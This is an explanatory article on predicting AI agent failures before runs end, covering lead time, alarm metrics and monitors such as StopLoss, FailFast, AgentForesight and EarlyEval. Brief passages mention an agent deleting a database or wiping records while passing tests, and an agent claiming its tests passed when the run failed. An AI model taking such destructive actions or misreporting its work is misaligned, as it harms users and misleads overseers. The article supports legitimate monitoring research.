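# Predicting AI Agent Failures in Advance Compared with Reacting After They Happen

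## What it means to predict an agent's failure

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions and sees the result of each one before it chooses the next. Most current agents are large language models with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system. A step is one action together with the resulting observation. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first step to the last; papers also call it a trajectory, an episode or a rollout. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports that runs on software projects take from 20 to more than 100 steps, with an average of over 5,000 characters of text per step.

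Agents often fail, and people tend to notice the failure late in the run or after it ends. Failure prediction means estimating the chance that an unfinished run will fail, using only the steps taken so far. With a good estimate, a developer can stop the run, warn the agent or call in a person, instead of waiting for the result and then retrying or making repairs.

### A mistake at step 12

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that a calendar program shows some meetings an hour off. At step 12, the agent opens a data file, sees a column of times, and assumes they are local times, when they are actually in universal time. No error message appears. Over the next 47 steps, the agent rewrites the conversion code, writes a few tests based on the same assumption, and gets them to pass. At step 60, it declares the work finished, but the project's own tests then fail.

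Someone could have stepped in at three moments. The earliest was before the mistake took effect. A check can review an action the agent proposes and block it before it runs if it breaks a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where such checks raised the agent's success rate as well as its safety, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. In the calendar run, a check like this would probably have done little, since editing a conversion function breaks no rule.

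The next chance to predict the failure comes between steps 13 and 59, while the run is going wrong. A person or program monitoring the run might notice that the agent never looked up the time zone, and could warn it, undo its latest edits or restart the run. After step 60, the developer knows for certain that the run has failed because the tests failed, but the agent has already taken all 60 steps.

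The calendar run is invented, but real ones look much like it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For each run, it identified the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered (called lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. These occurred at median steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Unverified assumptions were the most common cause of the deciding errors, accounting for 30.7% of them.

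In one of these runs, the agent tried to move into the project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output for success. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program found no repository there. The study's models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact step numbers may not hold for newer agents.

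### Prediction, detection and diagnosis

A prediction is made before the outcome is settled. At step 30 of the calendar run, the agent could still check the time zone and fix its mistake, so a forecaster can only give a probability of failure. Even an excellent forecaster will assign a 70% risk of failure to some runs that succeed.

Detection means recognising a failure that has already occurred, such as a crashed command, a loop of repeated actions or a wrong final answer. *Sentry* (2026), a system that monitors agents and helps them recover, relies on detection. It prompts its monitoring model to judge only whether the recent steps contain a failure (an invalid action, a stall or an unsupported assumption), not whether the task will eventually succeed. The same signal can serve for detection or prediction, depending on when one reads it. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026)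 asks agents to state their confidence at every step, then uses the last figure to detect failure and the earlier ones to predict it.

Diagnosis begins once a run is known to have failed, and its task is to find where the run went wrong. Wang and colleagues look for the "earliest decisive error", the first step that, if replaced while everything before it stayed the same, would have turned failure into success. In the calendar run, that is step 12. Two annotators marked this step in 102 failed runs by coding agents. As a check, they took 30 of the runs, corrected the marked step and let the agent continue from there. All 30 then succeeded, which is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though correcting a different step might also have worked.

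A diagnosis tool is of little use on an unfinished run. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools assume the run failed, and at step 30 nobody knows that yet. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues train a model to do what they call online auditing. After every step, the model sees the run so far and must either let it continue or raise an alarm and name the faulty step. An alarm at step 12 of the calendar run would both detect an error and predict a failure 48 steps later.

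An agent can make an error and still complete its task. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A predictor that flags every error as a failure will therefore raise many false alarms.

Acting on a risk score also requires a threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A failure predictor and its alarm threshold together make a monitor. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a monitor that reads the three latest steps of a coding run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, computes a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm once the score reaches the threshold. The action that follows an alarm is the intervention. In *StopLoss* the intervention is to end the run, but it could also be a warning or a question to a person.

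### Lead time and the prediction window

Failure prediction is older than language models, and the earlier work also applies to agents. Engineers who kept servers and telephone systems running called it online failure prediction, and *A survey of online failure prediction methods* (Salfner, Lenk and Malek, 2010) brought the field's methods together. A later lecture, *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2012), gives the aim as using data from the running system to identify situations that will probably evolve into a failure. The output can be a yes or no, or a continuous measure of risk.

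Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of. The prediction window is the period in which the failure should then occur. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (Dória and Campos, 2026) sets out both terms, drawing on the 2010 survey. With lead time L and window W, a prediction made at time t covers the interval from t + L to t + L + W. The paper uses five seconds for both, so a prediction made at second 100 covers seconds 105 to 110.

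Slower systems need longer lead times. In *Error Log Processing for Accurate Failure Prediction*, Salfner and Tschirpke used a five-minute lead time to predict failures in a commercial telecommunication system. A failure there meant a five-minute interval in which more than 0.01% of calls took longer than 250 milliseconds to get a response.

How much lead time is enough depends on how the prediction will be used. In *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021) measure lead time from the original fault rather than from the alarm, and require it to be long enough to both make the prediction and carry out the preventive action. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), which deals with saving a program's state before a crash, recommends counting a warning as a missed failure if it arrives too late to save anything.

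For agents, lead time is usually counted in steps rather than seconds, and it is less obvious when the failure happens. The calendar run fails its tests at step 60, so an alarm at step 30 has a lead time of 30 steps, and stopping there saves half the run. But if by step 20 the agent has built so much on the wrong time zone that it will never recover, the same alarm comes ten steps too late to correct the run with a warning.

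### Failing the task and doing harm

Predicting an agent's failure can mean predicting that the run will end without accomplishing its task, or that the agent is about to do something harmful, such as deleting the calendar's database to start from a clean copy. Either can happen without the other. An agent can wipe a customer's records and still pass every test, and the calendar agent in the example fails its task without hurting anyone.

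The forecasts differ in how far ahead they look. A forecast of task failure covers the rest of the run, while a forecast of a harmful action may cover only the next step. One step of warning is enough to stop a deletion but saves almost no computation.

The harm from a missed failure also depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) as reversible. A developer can repeat a failed coding run in a sandbox as often as the budget allows, but repeating a run does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

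Forecasts of harm can also extend more than one step ahead. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that the agent will stay within its safety rules from its current state onward, and intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold the user sets. According to the paper, earlier monitors react only when a step breaks a rule or is about to.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose an agent makes ten runs, and at step 20 of each a predictor gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Nobody intervenes, so that the true outcomes come out. Four runs fail; their scores were 90, 80, 65 and 30. Six succeed, with scores of 70, 60, 40, 25, 20 and 10. If the monitor raises an alarm at 50 or above, the results look like this:

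| | Run failed | Run succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 correct alarms | 2 false alarms | 5 |
| No alarm | 1 missed failure | 4 runs rightly left alone | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor caught, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs on which the monitor raised an alarm, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Liang and colleagues call this last figure the false-kill rate when every alarm stops the run, and they call its complement, here 67%, success retention.

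These figures all change with the threshold. At a threshold of 75, the monitor would flag only the runs with scores of 90 and 80, which would raise precision to 100%, lower the false-positive rate to zero, and reduce recall to 50%. Where to set the threshold depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. If an agent failed in only 4 runs out of 100, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same as at the original threshold, the monitor would raise 3 correct alarms and 32 false ones, and its precision would be about 9%.

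Most papers report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Four of the ten runs failed and six succeeded, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs to compare. The failed runs with scores of 90 and 80 each outrank all six successes, the one with 65 outranks five, and the one with 30 outranks three. The failed run therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. The curve in its name plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

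AUROC does not measure how early a warning comes. When the runs belong to many different tasks, a high AUROC may show only that the predictor can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, also compute AUROC within a single task.

A monitor can have high precision but low recall and little lead time. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run was already past lock-in. Across 2,659 such tests drawn from 600 runs, the model's alarms had a precision of 82%. Its recall was 18.2% when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. The median lead time before lock-in was zero, so most of the correct alarms came when the run was already lost.

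### Acting early or waiting

Acting early can reduce wasted work. Only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied ended soon after lock-in, and agents that had misjudged the cause of their trouble kept trying to fix the wrong thing for a median of 21 more steps. Some warning does seem to be available in time. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from the model's internal activations as early as the first round of interaction. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, Liang and colleagues cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% while 99% of the successful runs still finished. That saving is modest, and the stronger reason to act early is that nobody can undo deletions and payments by the time the result is known.

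The argument for waiting is that the evidence gets much better as a run proceeds. In web-research tasks, Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.85 for the agent's stated confidence at the last step, while no signal they tried exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. They attribute this largely to agents changing course, since doubts at step 15 often concern a line of search that the agent later drops. For coding agents, *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that the first 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a run were no better than chance for predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. Early alarms can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94. When they used its alarms to undo an agent's actions or to send it warnings, one model's success rate fell by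 26 percentage points.

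## Training a predictor on the agent's recent steps

The value of an early alarm depends on the quality of the risk score behind it. Most developers of agent monitors get that score from machine learning. They collect finished runs, split each one into the partial runs that would have been available to a monitor at the time, and label each partial run with the final outcome. They then train a model to predict the outcome from the partial run. On a new run, the model computes a risk score from the latest steps. Developers don't have to define in advance what a failing run looks like, and ordinary use produces more training data wherever a test suite or similar check can determine the outcome.

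### From finished runs to a risk score

StopLoss, the coding monitor described earlier, closely follows this method. Liang and colleagues started with runs of two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) using a command line to work on tasks from SWE-rebench, a large collection of programming tasks. They set aside 219 tasks from separate software projects to choose between versions of the monitor, and trained on the other 4,867.

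Each training example is a window of the agent's three latest steps, plus a count of the steps taken so far. An action includes the agent's written reasoning as well as its commands. Long actions are trimmed to 700 characters and long observations to 900, so that the whole input fits in 1,600 tokens. The 4,867 tasks yielded 61,315 windows, or about 13 per task. The window leaves out the bug report, so the monitor can use only the recent steps and the step count.

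Each window gets one of three labels. Every window from a failed run gets ABORT, so the windows at steps 5, 30 and 59 of the calendar run would all get ABORT. Windows from a successful run get CONTINUE, except those at the last two steps, which get DELIVER. The DELIVER label is used only in training, not in deciding whether to stop.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to produce the right label after each window. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the scores.

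To get a score, the monitor does not need to write an answer. A language model assigns every possible next token a number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. StopLoss takes the logits z for the first token of each label and computes the share that belongs to ABORT:

s = exp(z_ABORT) / [exp(z_ABORT) + exp(z_CONTINUE) + exp(z_DELIVER)]

If the three logits were 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the score would be 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. The monitor repeats this at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. Each check runs each of the five models once and costs about $0.00024 in total.

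### What the training adds

Liang and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,523 runs by two agents, one built on GPT-5.6 Luna and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so a late window is more likely to come from a failure, whatever it contains. To keep this from inflating the results, they sorted the windows into four groups by how much money the run had already spent, computed AUROC within each group, and averaged the four.

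| Agent and task set | Same model, untrained | StopLoss | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 0.491 | 0.622 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 0.452 | 0.614 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0.512 | 0.561 | 0.471 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 0.511 | 0.579 | 0.513 |

Without training, the 7-billion-parameter model ranks runs by their risk of failure about as well as chance. Training on outcomes makes it modestly better from the first check, at step 5. Its AUROC there on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs was 0.642 on Verified and 0.645 on Pro, compared with 0.494 and 0.450 for the untrained model.

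The monitor scored lower on Claude's runs, probably because all the training runs came from GPT models. At step 8 on Verified, it scored 0.627 on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.578 on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents differ in how they use tools and respond to errors, so a pattern that precedes failure in one may be harmless in another.

The windows also contain more information than the small monitor extracts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.747 on the same text from Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified, but each check cost more than 300 times as much. A large model is not always that much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.633 on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on Verified, barely above StopLoss.

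### One label for a whole run

The first 11 steps of the calendar run were sound, but outcome labelling marks every window from those steps as ABORT because the label records how the run ended. A run can end badly for reasons that had not yet arisen when the window closed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not prove that a run was beyond recovery.

A predictor can still learn correct forecasts when each window is labelled by its run's final outcome, even though individual labels may be misleading. Suppose windows of a certain kind appear at step 5 in 100 training runs, and 30 of those runs later fail. The training data then contains 30 such windows labelled ABORT and 70 labelled CONTINUE. The score that minimises the training loss on them is 0.3, which is the correct forecast.

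Learning the average takes a lot of data. Early in a run, the windows of future failures and future successes look much alike, so the labels there are mostly noise, and the model needs many runs to learn the small differences. The average also reflects the agents that produced the training runs, so an agent that recovers more often from the same kind of trouble has a lower risk than its score indicates. A score of 0.3 also does not identify a faulty step, which a developer would need to know to undo it.

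Two runs on SWE-bench Verified show how a monitor trained this way can go wrong. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent reported that its own tests passed and that it was ready to finish. The run failed, but the monitor's score never rose above 0.550, below the alarm threshold of 0.876. A similar window from a successful run would have been labeled DELIVER, and three steps of text give little basis for distinguishing the two. In a task from the scikit-learn library, the agent was struggling at step 20 to get its terminal working again. The score reached 0.955, but the agent went on to solve the task.

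### Using test results and repeated attempts

One remedy is to add a training signal that changes during the run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for FailFast, a monitor whose alarms can trigger a fresh attempt at the task. Each SWE-bench task comes with tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For every finished training run, the researchers replayed the agent's commands in a clean copy of the project and ran those tests on the code after each edit. They then trained the monitor to predict the share of tests that passed, as a second target.

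If a task has four such tests and the agent's edit at step 30 makes one of them pass, the target rises from 0 to 0.25 and stays there until another edit changes the result. The tests run only while the training data is being prepared, so on a live run the monitor has to estimate progress from the text alone.

This helps most when an agent fixes a bug in stages. In the calendar run, the target might stay at zero throughout, so it would not distinguish the sound step 10 from the hopeless step 50. In a successful run where the agent fixes everything in one late edit, the target would also stay at zero until that edit.

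FailFast's other training signal comes from repeated attempts. The researchers had an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 11 times. When some attempts at a task succeeded and others failed, they paired a partial run of each kind from about the same point. The monitor gives each partial run a score for eventual success, and training adds a penalty that depends on the gap between the two scores:

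penalty = −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here s₊ is the score of the successful attempt and s₋ is the score of the failed one. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the successful attempt leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Both attempts are at the same task, so the monitor cannot reduce this penalty by learning which tasks are hard. The full training loss is the error in predicting the outcome, plus 0.5 times the error in predicting test progress and 0.25 times this penalty.

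FailFast is much smaller than StopLoss, with 0.6 billion parameters, but takes more input: the task description, the last eight steps, and the latest step that changed the code. A final formula combines FailFast's outcome score, its estimate of test progress, and how much of the 100-step limit the agent has used. FailFast cannot raise an alarm before step 20 because the scores from the opening steps are too noisy.

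Wang and colleagues trained on 350 tasks, used 50 for validation, and tested on the remaining 100, with five runs per task. At a threshold expected to wrongly stop 5% of successful runs, FailFast caught 30.5% of the failures by Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20.4% of all tokens. A rule based only on step count caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. At a threshold expected to wrongly stop 25%, FailFast caught 68.3% of failures and the step-count rule caught 50.9%.

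The step-count rule does well enough to suggest that many of the failures any monitor catches are runs that have gone on too long. FailFast's main advantage is catching some of them earlier. On the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, FailFast and the rule both caught 34.7% of failures at the strict threshold, but FailFast saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with 10.9% for the rule.

The evidence for the test-progress signal is mixed. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, adding the signal raised the share of failures caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 25% false-positive rate, the share fell from 72.2% to 70.3%, a difference of about five runs. A similar signal from tests that should keep passing did not consistently help, and the researchers dropped it.

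The monitor's inputs and the number of runs used to train it had larger effects. At a false-positive rate of 15% on Qwen3.6-27B, the full version caught 58.1% of failures. Without the recent steps it caught 44.9%, and without the task description 48.5%. Training on three attempts per task instead of 11 lowered the figure to 49.7%, and six attempts were no better than three. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one of 4 billion lowered it to 47.3%. The researchers did not test the monitor without the matched pairs, so the pairs' contribution is unknown.

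### Labelling the decisive error

A more direct remedy is to label the step where the run went wrong. AgentForesight, the online auditor, learns from such labels. It monitors groups of language-model agents that share a task, such as one that writes code and another that tests it. For the calendar run, the labels would be "continue" through step 11 and an alarm at step 12.

Labels like these take a lot of work to produce, because someone or something has to find the decisive error in each failed run. Zhang and colleagues produced many of their labels by planting errors. They took a successful run, rewrote one step so that it contained a mistake, such as a slip in a calculation or a skipped check, and kept the result only if the run then failed. For runs that had failed on their own, they asked GPT-5.4 five times to propose the decisive step, then had it check each proposal three times. At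 least two of the three checks had to confirm that the error was real, substantive, decisive and the earliest of its kind.

The resulting collection, AFTraj-2K, holds 2,272 runs on coding, mathematics, and tool-based tasks such as web research. It includes 1,158 successful runs with no known errors and 1,114 failed runs with a marked step. The runs are short, averaging 11.5 turns.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees pairs of partial runs that differ by a single step. One stops just before the decisive error, so the right answer is to continue, and the other includes the error, so the right answer is to raise an alarm. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer it tries. A correct "continue" earns a full point. A correct alarm earns more the closer it is to the marked step, and part of the reward is for naming the responsible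 agent. Raising an alarm on a sound run, or failing to raise one after an error, loses the model a point.

The researchers scored the auditor with Exact-F1, which combines the share of failed runs in which it flagged exactly the right step with the share of its alarms that were at the right step. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.4 out of 100, up from 21.1 before training. Using only the first stage of training gave 35.6, and using only the second gave 50.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models they tried, scored 46.6. When the trained auditor detected a failure, the step it flagged was off by 0.59 steps on average, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

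These figures are impressive, but planted errors in the data probably inflate them. All 247 failed coding runs and 333 of the 397 failed mathematics runs contain planted errors, and in those two areas the auditor beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 27 to 30 points. In the third area, where 322 of the 470 failed runs had gone wrong naturally, its lead was only 7 points. The areas differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if planted errors were easier to learn than natural ones. Some of the auditor's skill carries over to other systems. On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, it identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1.

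The auditor raised an alarm on 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice. Zhang and colleagues had removed successful runs that contained a failed tool call or a step that strayed from its goal, so that the auditor would not learn to ignore errors. Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs with errors are common.

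### Counting what the agent does

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-boosted decision trees as its predictor instead of a language model. These are a long series of small trees of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the errors of those before it. The method is meant to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run once its result is clear, so it predicts success as well as failure.

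They keep outcome labelling and put the effort into the inputs. At every step, EarlyEval computes about 500 numbers from the whole run so far:

- Counts and timings of what the agent has done, such as the number of edits, the steps since the last test, repeated actions, and whether the count of failing tests is going down.
- A compressed record of the words in the task, the agent's actions and the responses to them.
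- Where a reference solution exists, the overlap between the files and functions the agent has touched and those in the solution.

The researchers also correct for run length, because long runs would otherwise dominate the training. A 60-step run produces 61 partial runs, counting the one before the first step, while a 20-step run produces 21. They weight each partial run by 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of steps in the full run, so that every full run counts equally.

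EarlyEval uses one set of trees to estimate the chance of success and another to estimate the chance of failure, each with its own threshold. When either estimate reaches its threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records that outcome. The two estimates have exactly opposite targets, so a single model with an upper and a lower threshold could do much the same job. The separate thresholds matter more than the separate models, because success and failure are not equally easy to recognise.

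Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 runs, each time training on all agents but one and testing on the one left out. On SWE-bench Verified, with both thresholds at 0.95, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs, correctly predicted the outcome of about 95% of those, and saved 26% of all steps. On Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, it saved 23% of steps with thresholds of 0.90. The success predictor never triggered a stop on Toolathlon, and the failure predictor was right 96.6% of the time.

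On TerminalBench, the saving was 25.4% when the training data excluded the tested agent's language model. It was 17.7%, at a lower threshold, when the data instead excluded the agent's scaffold, the program that supplies the model with tools and instructions. Many of EarlyEval's inputs are counts and timings, which change with a new scaffold. Leaving these out on SWE-bench Verified cut the saving from 26.0% to 16.4%, whereas leaving out all the text made almost no difference.

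In the same test, a fine-tuned language model with 0.5 billion parameters that read the raw text saved 17.9% of steps and was less accurate than the trees, which used well-chosen counts. EarlyEval has a narrower purpose than live monitoring. Its training data includes other agents' attempts at the same tasks it is tested on, so it can learn how hard each task is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that in the first five steps, EarlyEval could barely distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task.

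In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce a run even further by replacing each message with a symbol for the kind of action it contains, such as "search", "edit" or "run". They then build a finite-state machine, a diagram with a starting state, one state for each symbol, and arrows for the transitions that occurred in the training runs. Across 12 datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

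Counting how often each transition occurs gives its probability P, and the surprise of a step is −log₂ P. Suppose an edit is followed by another edit one time in eight in successful runs and one time in two in failed runs. A second edit in a row then has a surprise of 3 bits when P comes from successful runs and 1 bit when it comes from failed runs. A run resembles the failures if its average surprise is higher with probabilities from successful runs than with those from failed runs. Cho and colleagues feed measures of surprise and statistics for each state into a classifier.

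The best AUROC was 0.94, on customer-service tasks for a telecom company, and the AUROC on SWE-agent's coding runs was 0.80. Both come from complete runs, so they measure how well the method recognises a failure after it has happened. The method also discards the content of every message, so the calendar agent's decisive mistake, misreading a column of times, would appear in the machine as an ordinary "read" followed by an "edit".

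### How fractional checkpoints leak a run's length

To find out how early a predictor works, researchers have to score only the first part of each finished run. A natural choice is to cut every run at the same fraction of its length, such as 25%. The predictor then scores a 20-step run at step 5 and an 80-step run at step 20.

Cutting each run at 25% of its length gives the predictor information it wouldn't have on a live run. Step 20 is the 25% point only if the run ends at step 80, which nobody can know at step 20. A predictor that receives 20 steps instead of 5 can infer that the run will be long, and long runs fail more often. It can therefore score well without finding any sign of trouble in the steps themselves.

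Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect of cutting runs at a percentage of their length by rebuilding Cho and colleagues' predictor and testing it on SWE-agent runs. Given the first 25% of each run, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.630. When they instead cut every run at the same step, chosen to give the predictor about the same amount to read, its AUROC fell to 0.566, which removed about half of its apparent advantage over guessing. Cutting at a fixed number of tokens gave 0.571. Predicting from the run's final length alone gave 0.614.

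A monitor can use the number of steps taken so far as an input because that number is always available. StopLoss uses it and runs its checks at fixed steps. FailFast uses the number of steps as a fraction of the 100-step limit, which is the same for every run and known from the start. Training labels, unlike inputs, can depend on later events, as all outcome labels do, because the monitor does not receive labels when it is running.

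Testing at fixed steps introduces a different distortion, because runs that end before step 20 drop out of any test at step 20. A predictor's scores at steps 5 and 20 may therefore differ merely because the remaining runs are easier or harder to tell apart. To check for this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also compared the early checkpoints on the same group of runs, all of which lasted at least ten turns.

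## The agent's own confidence and internal activations as warning signs

The predictors described so far use what an agent writes and does. The language model that drives the agent can also provide evidence about whether the agent will fail. A developer can prompt the model to rate its confidence, look up the probabilities it gave to the words it produced, or examine its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. Any model can be prompted for a confidence rating, but probabilities and activations are harder to get from closed models, so most research on them uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

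### Confidence in words and in probabilities

The simplest way to collect stated confidence is to have the agent attach a number from 0 to 100 to every action. The number's meaning depends on what the agent is asked. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to return useful information. In a separate check, they asked how likely the agent was to reach the correct answer by continuing along the same path. Neither question covers the chance that the agent drops its current approach and succeeds another way.

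Token probabilities require no question at all. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Perplexity summarises how likely the model found the tokens it actually wrote:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. If a model writes three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the perplexity is 2.23, equivalent to choosing each token from slightly more than two equally likely options. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

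Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the tokens it could have written at one position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.33. For a whole step, researchers either average the entropy over the step's tokens or take the highest value, which identifies the token with the most uncertain prediction.

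Both formulas measure uncertainty about the next word rather than about the task. An agent may assign similar probabilities to "check" and "inspect" when either would do, and then assign a high probability to a wrong command. *TRACER* (2026) points out that token-level confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself in a loop or misuses a tool.

### Weak at half-way, strong at the end

Li and colleagues tested these signals on five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The agents answered research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each model attempted each question eight times, making almost 26,000 runs.

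The confidence an agent stated at its last step was a good guide to whether its answer was right, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Individual results were between 0.74 and 0.92. These figures compare runs of different questions, so they partly reflect which questions were hard. The four token-probability measures Li and colleagues tried did worse on the same runs, averaging between 0.66 and 0.70, and perplexity was slightly worse than chance for DeepSeek-V3.2 on two of the benchmarks.

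Halfway through the run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90%, none reached 0.70. Li and colleagues raised the halfway AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62 by using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run. All five signals come from the same model, so they may well miss the same mistakes.

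Halfway here means half of a run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that cutting runs this way can make a predictor look more accurate than it is, so there is little reason to expect better results on live runs.

The agents were also overconfident. Their average stated confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% by the last step, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt does not reliably fix this. Rescaling the confidence scores would bring them closer to the true success rate, but it would not change how the runs are ranked, so the AUROC would stay the same.

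Li and colleagues also evaluated an alarm that fires when confidence is below 80, weighting the 15 combinations equally. At the halfway point, its precision was 68%, compared with about 62% for an alarm on every run. At the last step, its precision was 95%, but it caught only 46% of the failures.

### When an agent changes direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals largely to path switching, in which an agent abandons its current line of search for another. One BrowseComp question asked for someone who was a headmaster between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, stating a confidence of 70 and then 65. Its confidence fell to 60 when it switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, and to 55 when it combined the two clues. The combined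 search led it to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85, 90 and 95 as it confirmed the details.

The agent's confidence was lowest at the step that put it on the right track. A monitor that raised an alarm when confidence fell below 60 would have interrupted the agent at that step.

Li and colleagues counted such switches by searching the runs for phrases like "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average BrowseComp run had 8.5 switches. The true figures are probably higher, because the search found only 76% of the switches in 200 runs that they checked by hand.

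In the five steps before the last switch in each run, the rank correlation between stated confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Five steps after the switch, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

Hard questions could produce this pattern if they both caused more switching and made confidence less reliable. To check this, Li and colleagues sorted the BrowseComp questions into hard, medium and easy by how often one model, GLM-4.7, had solved them. Between the step before the last switch and the fifth step after it, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

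Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the change, but path switching may not fully explain it either. Steps after the last switch come later in the run, when the agent has read more and may already have an answer, so confidence would probably become more accurate by then even without a switch. A live monitor also can't determine whether a switch will be the last, so it can't identify when confidence becomes informative. For web research, Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to restart, which worked better in their tests than having the agent reflect mid-run.

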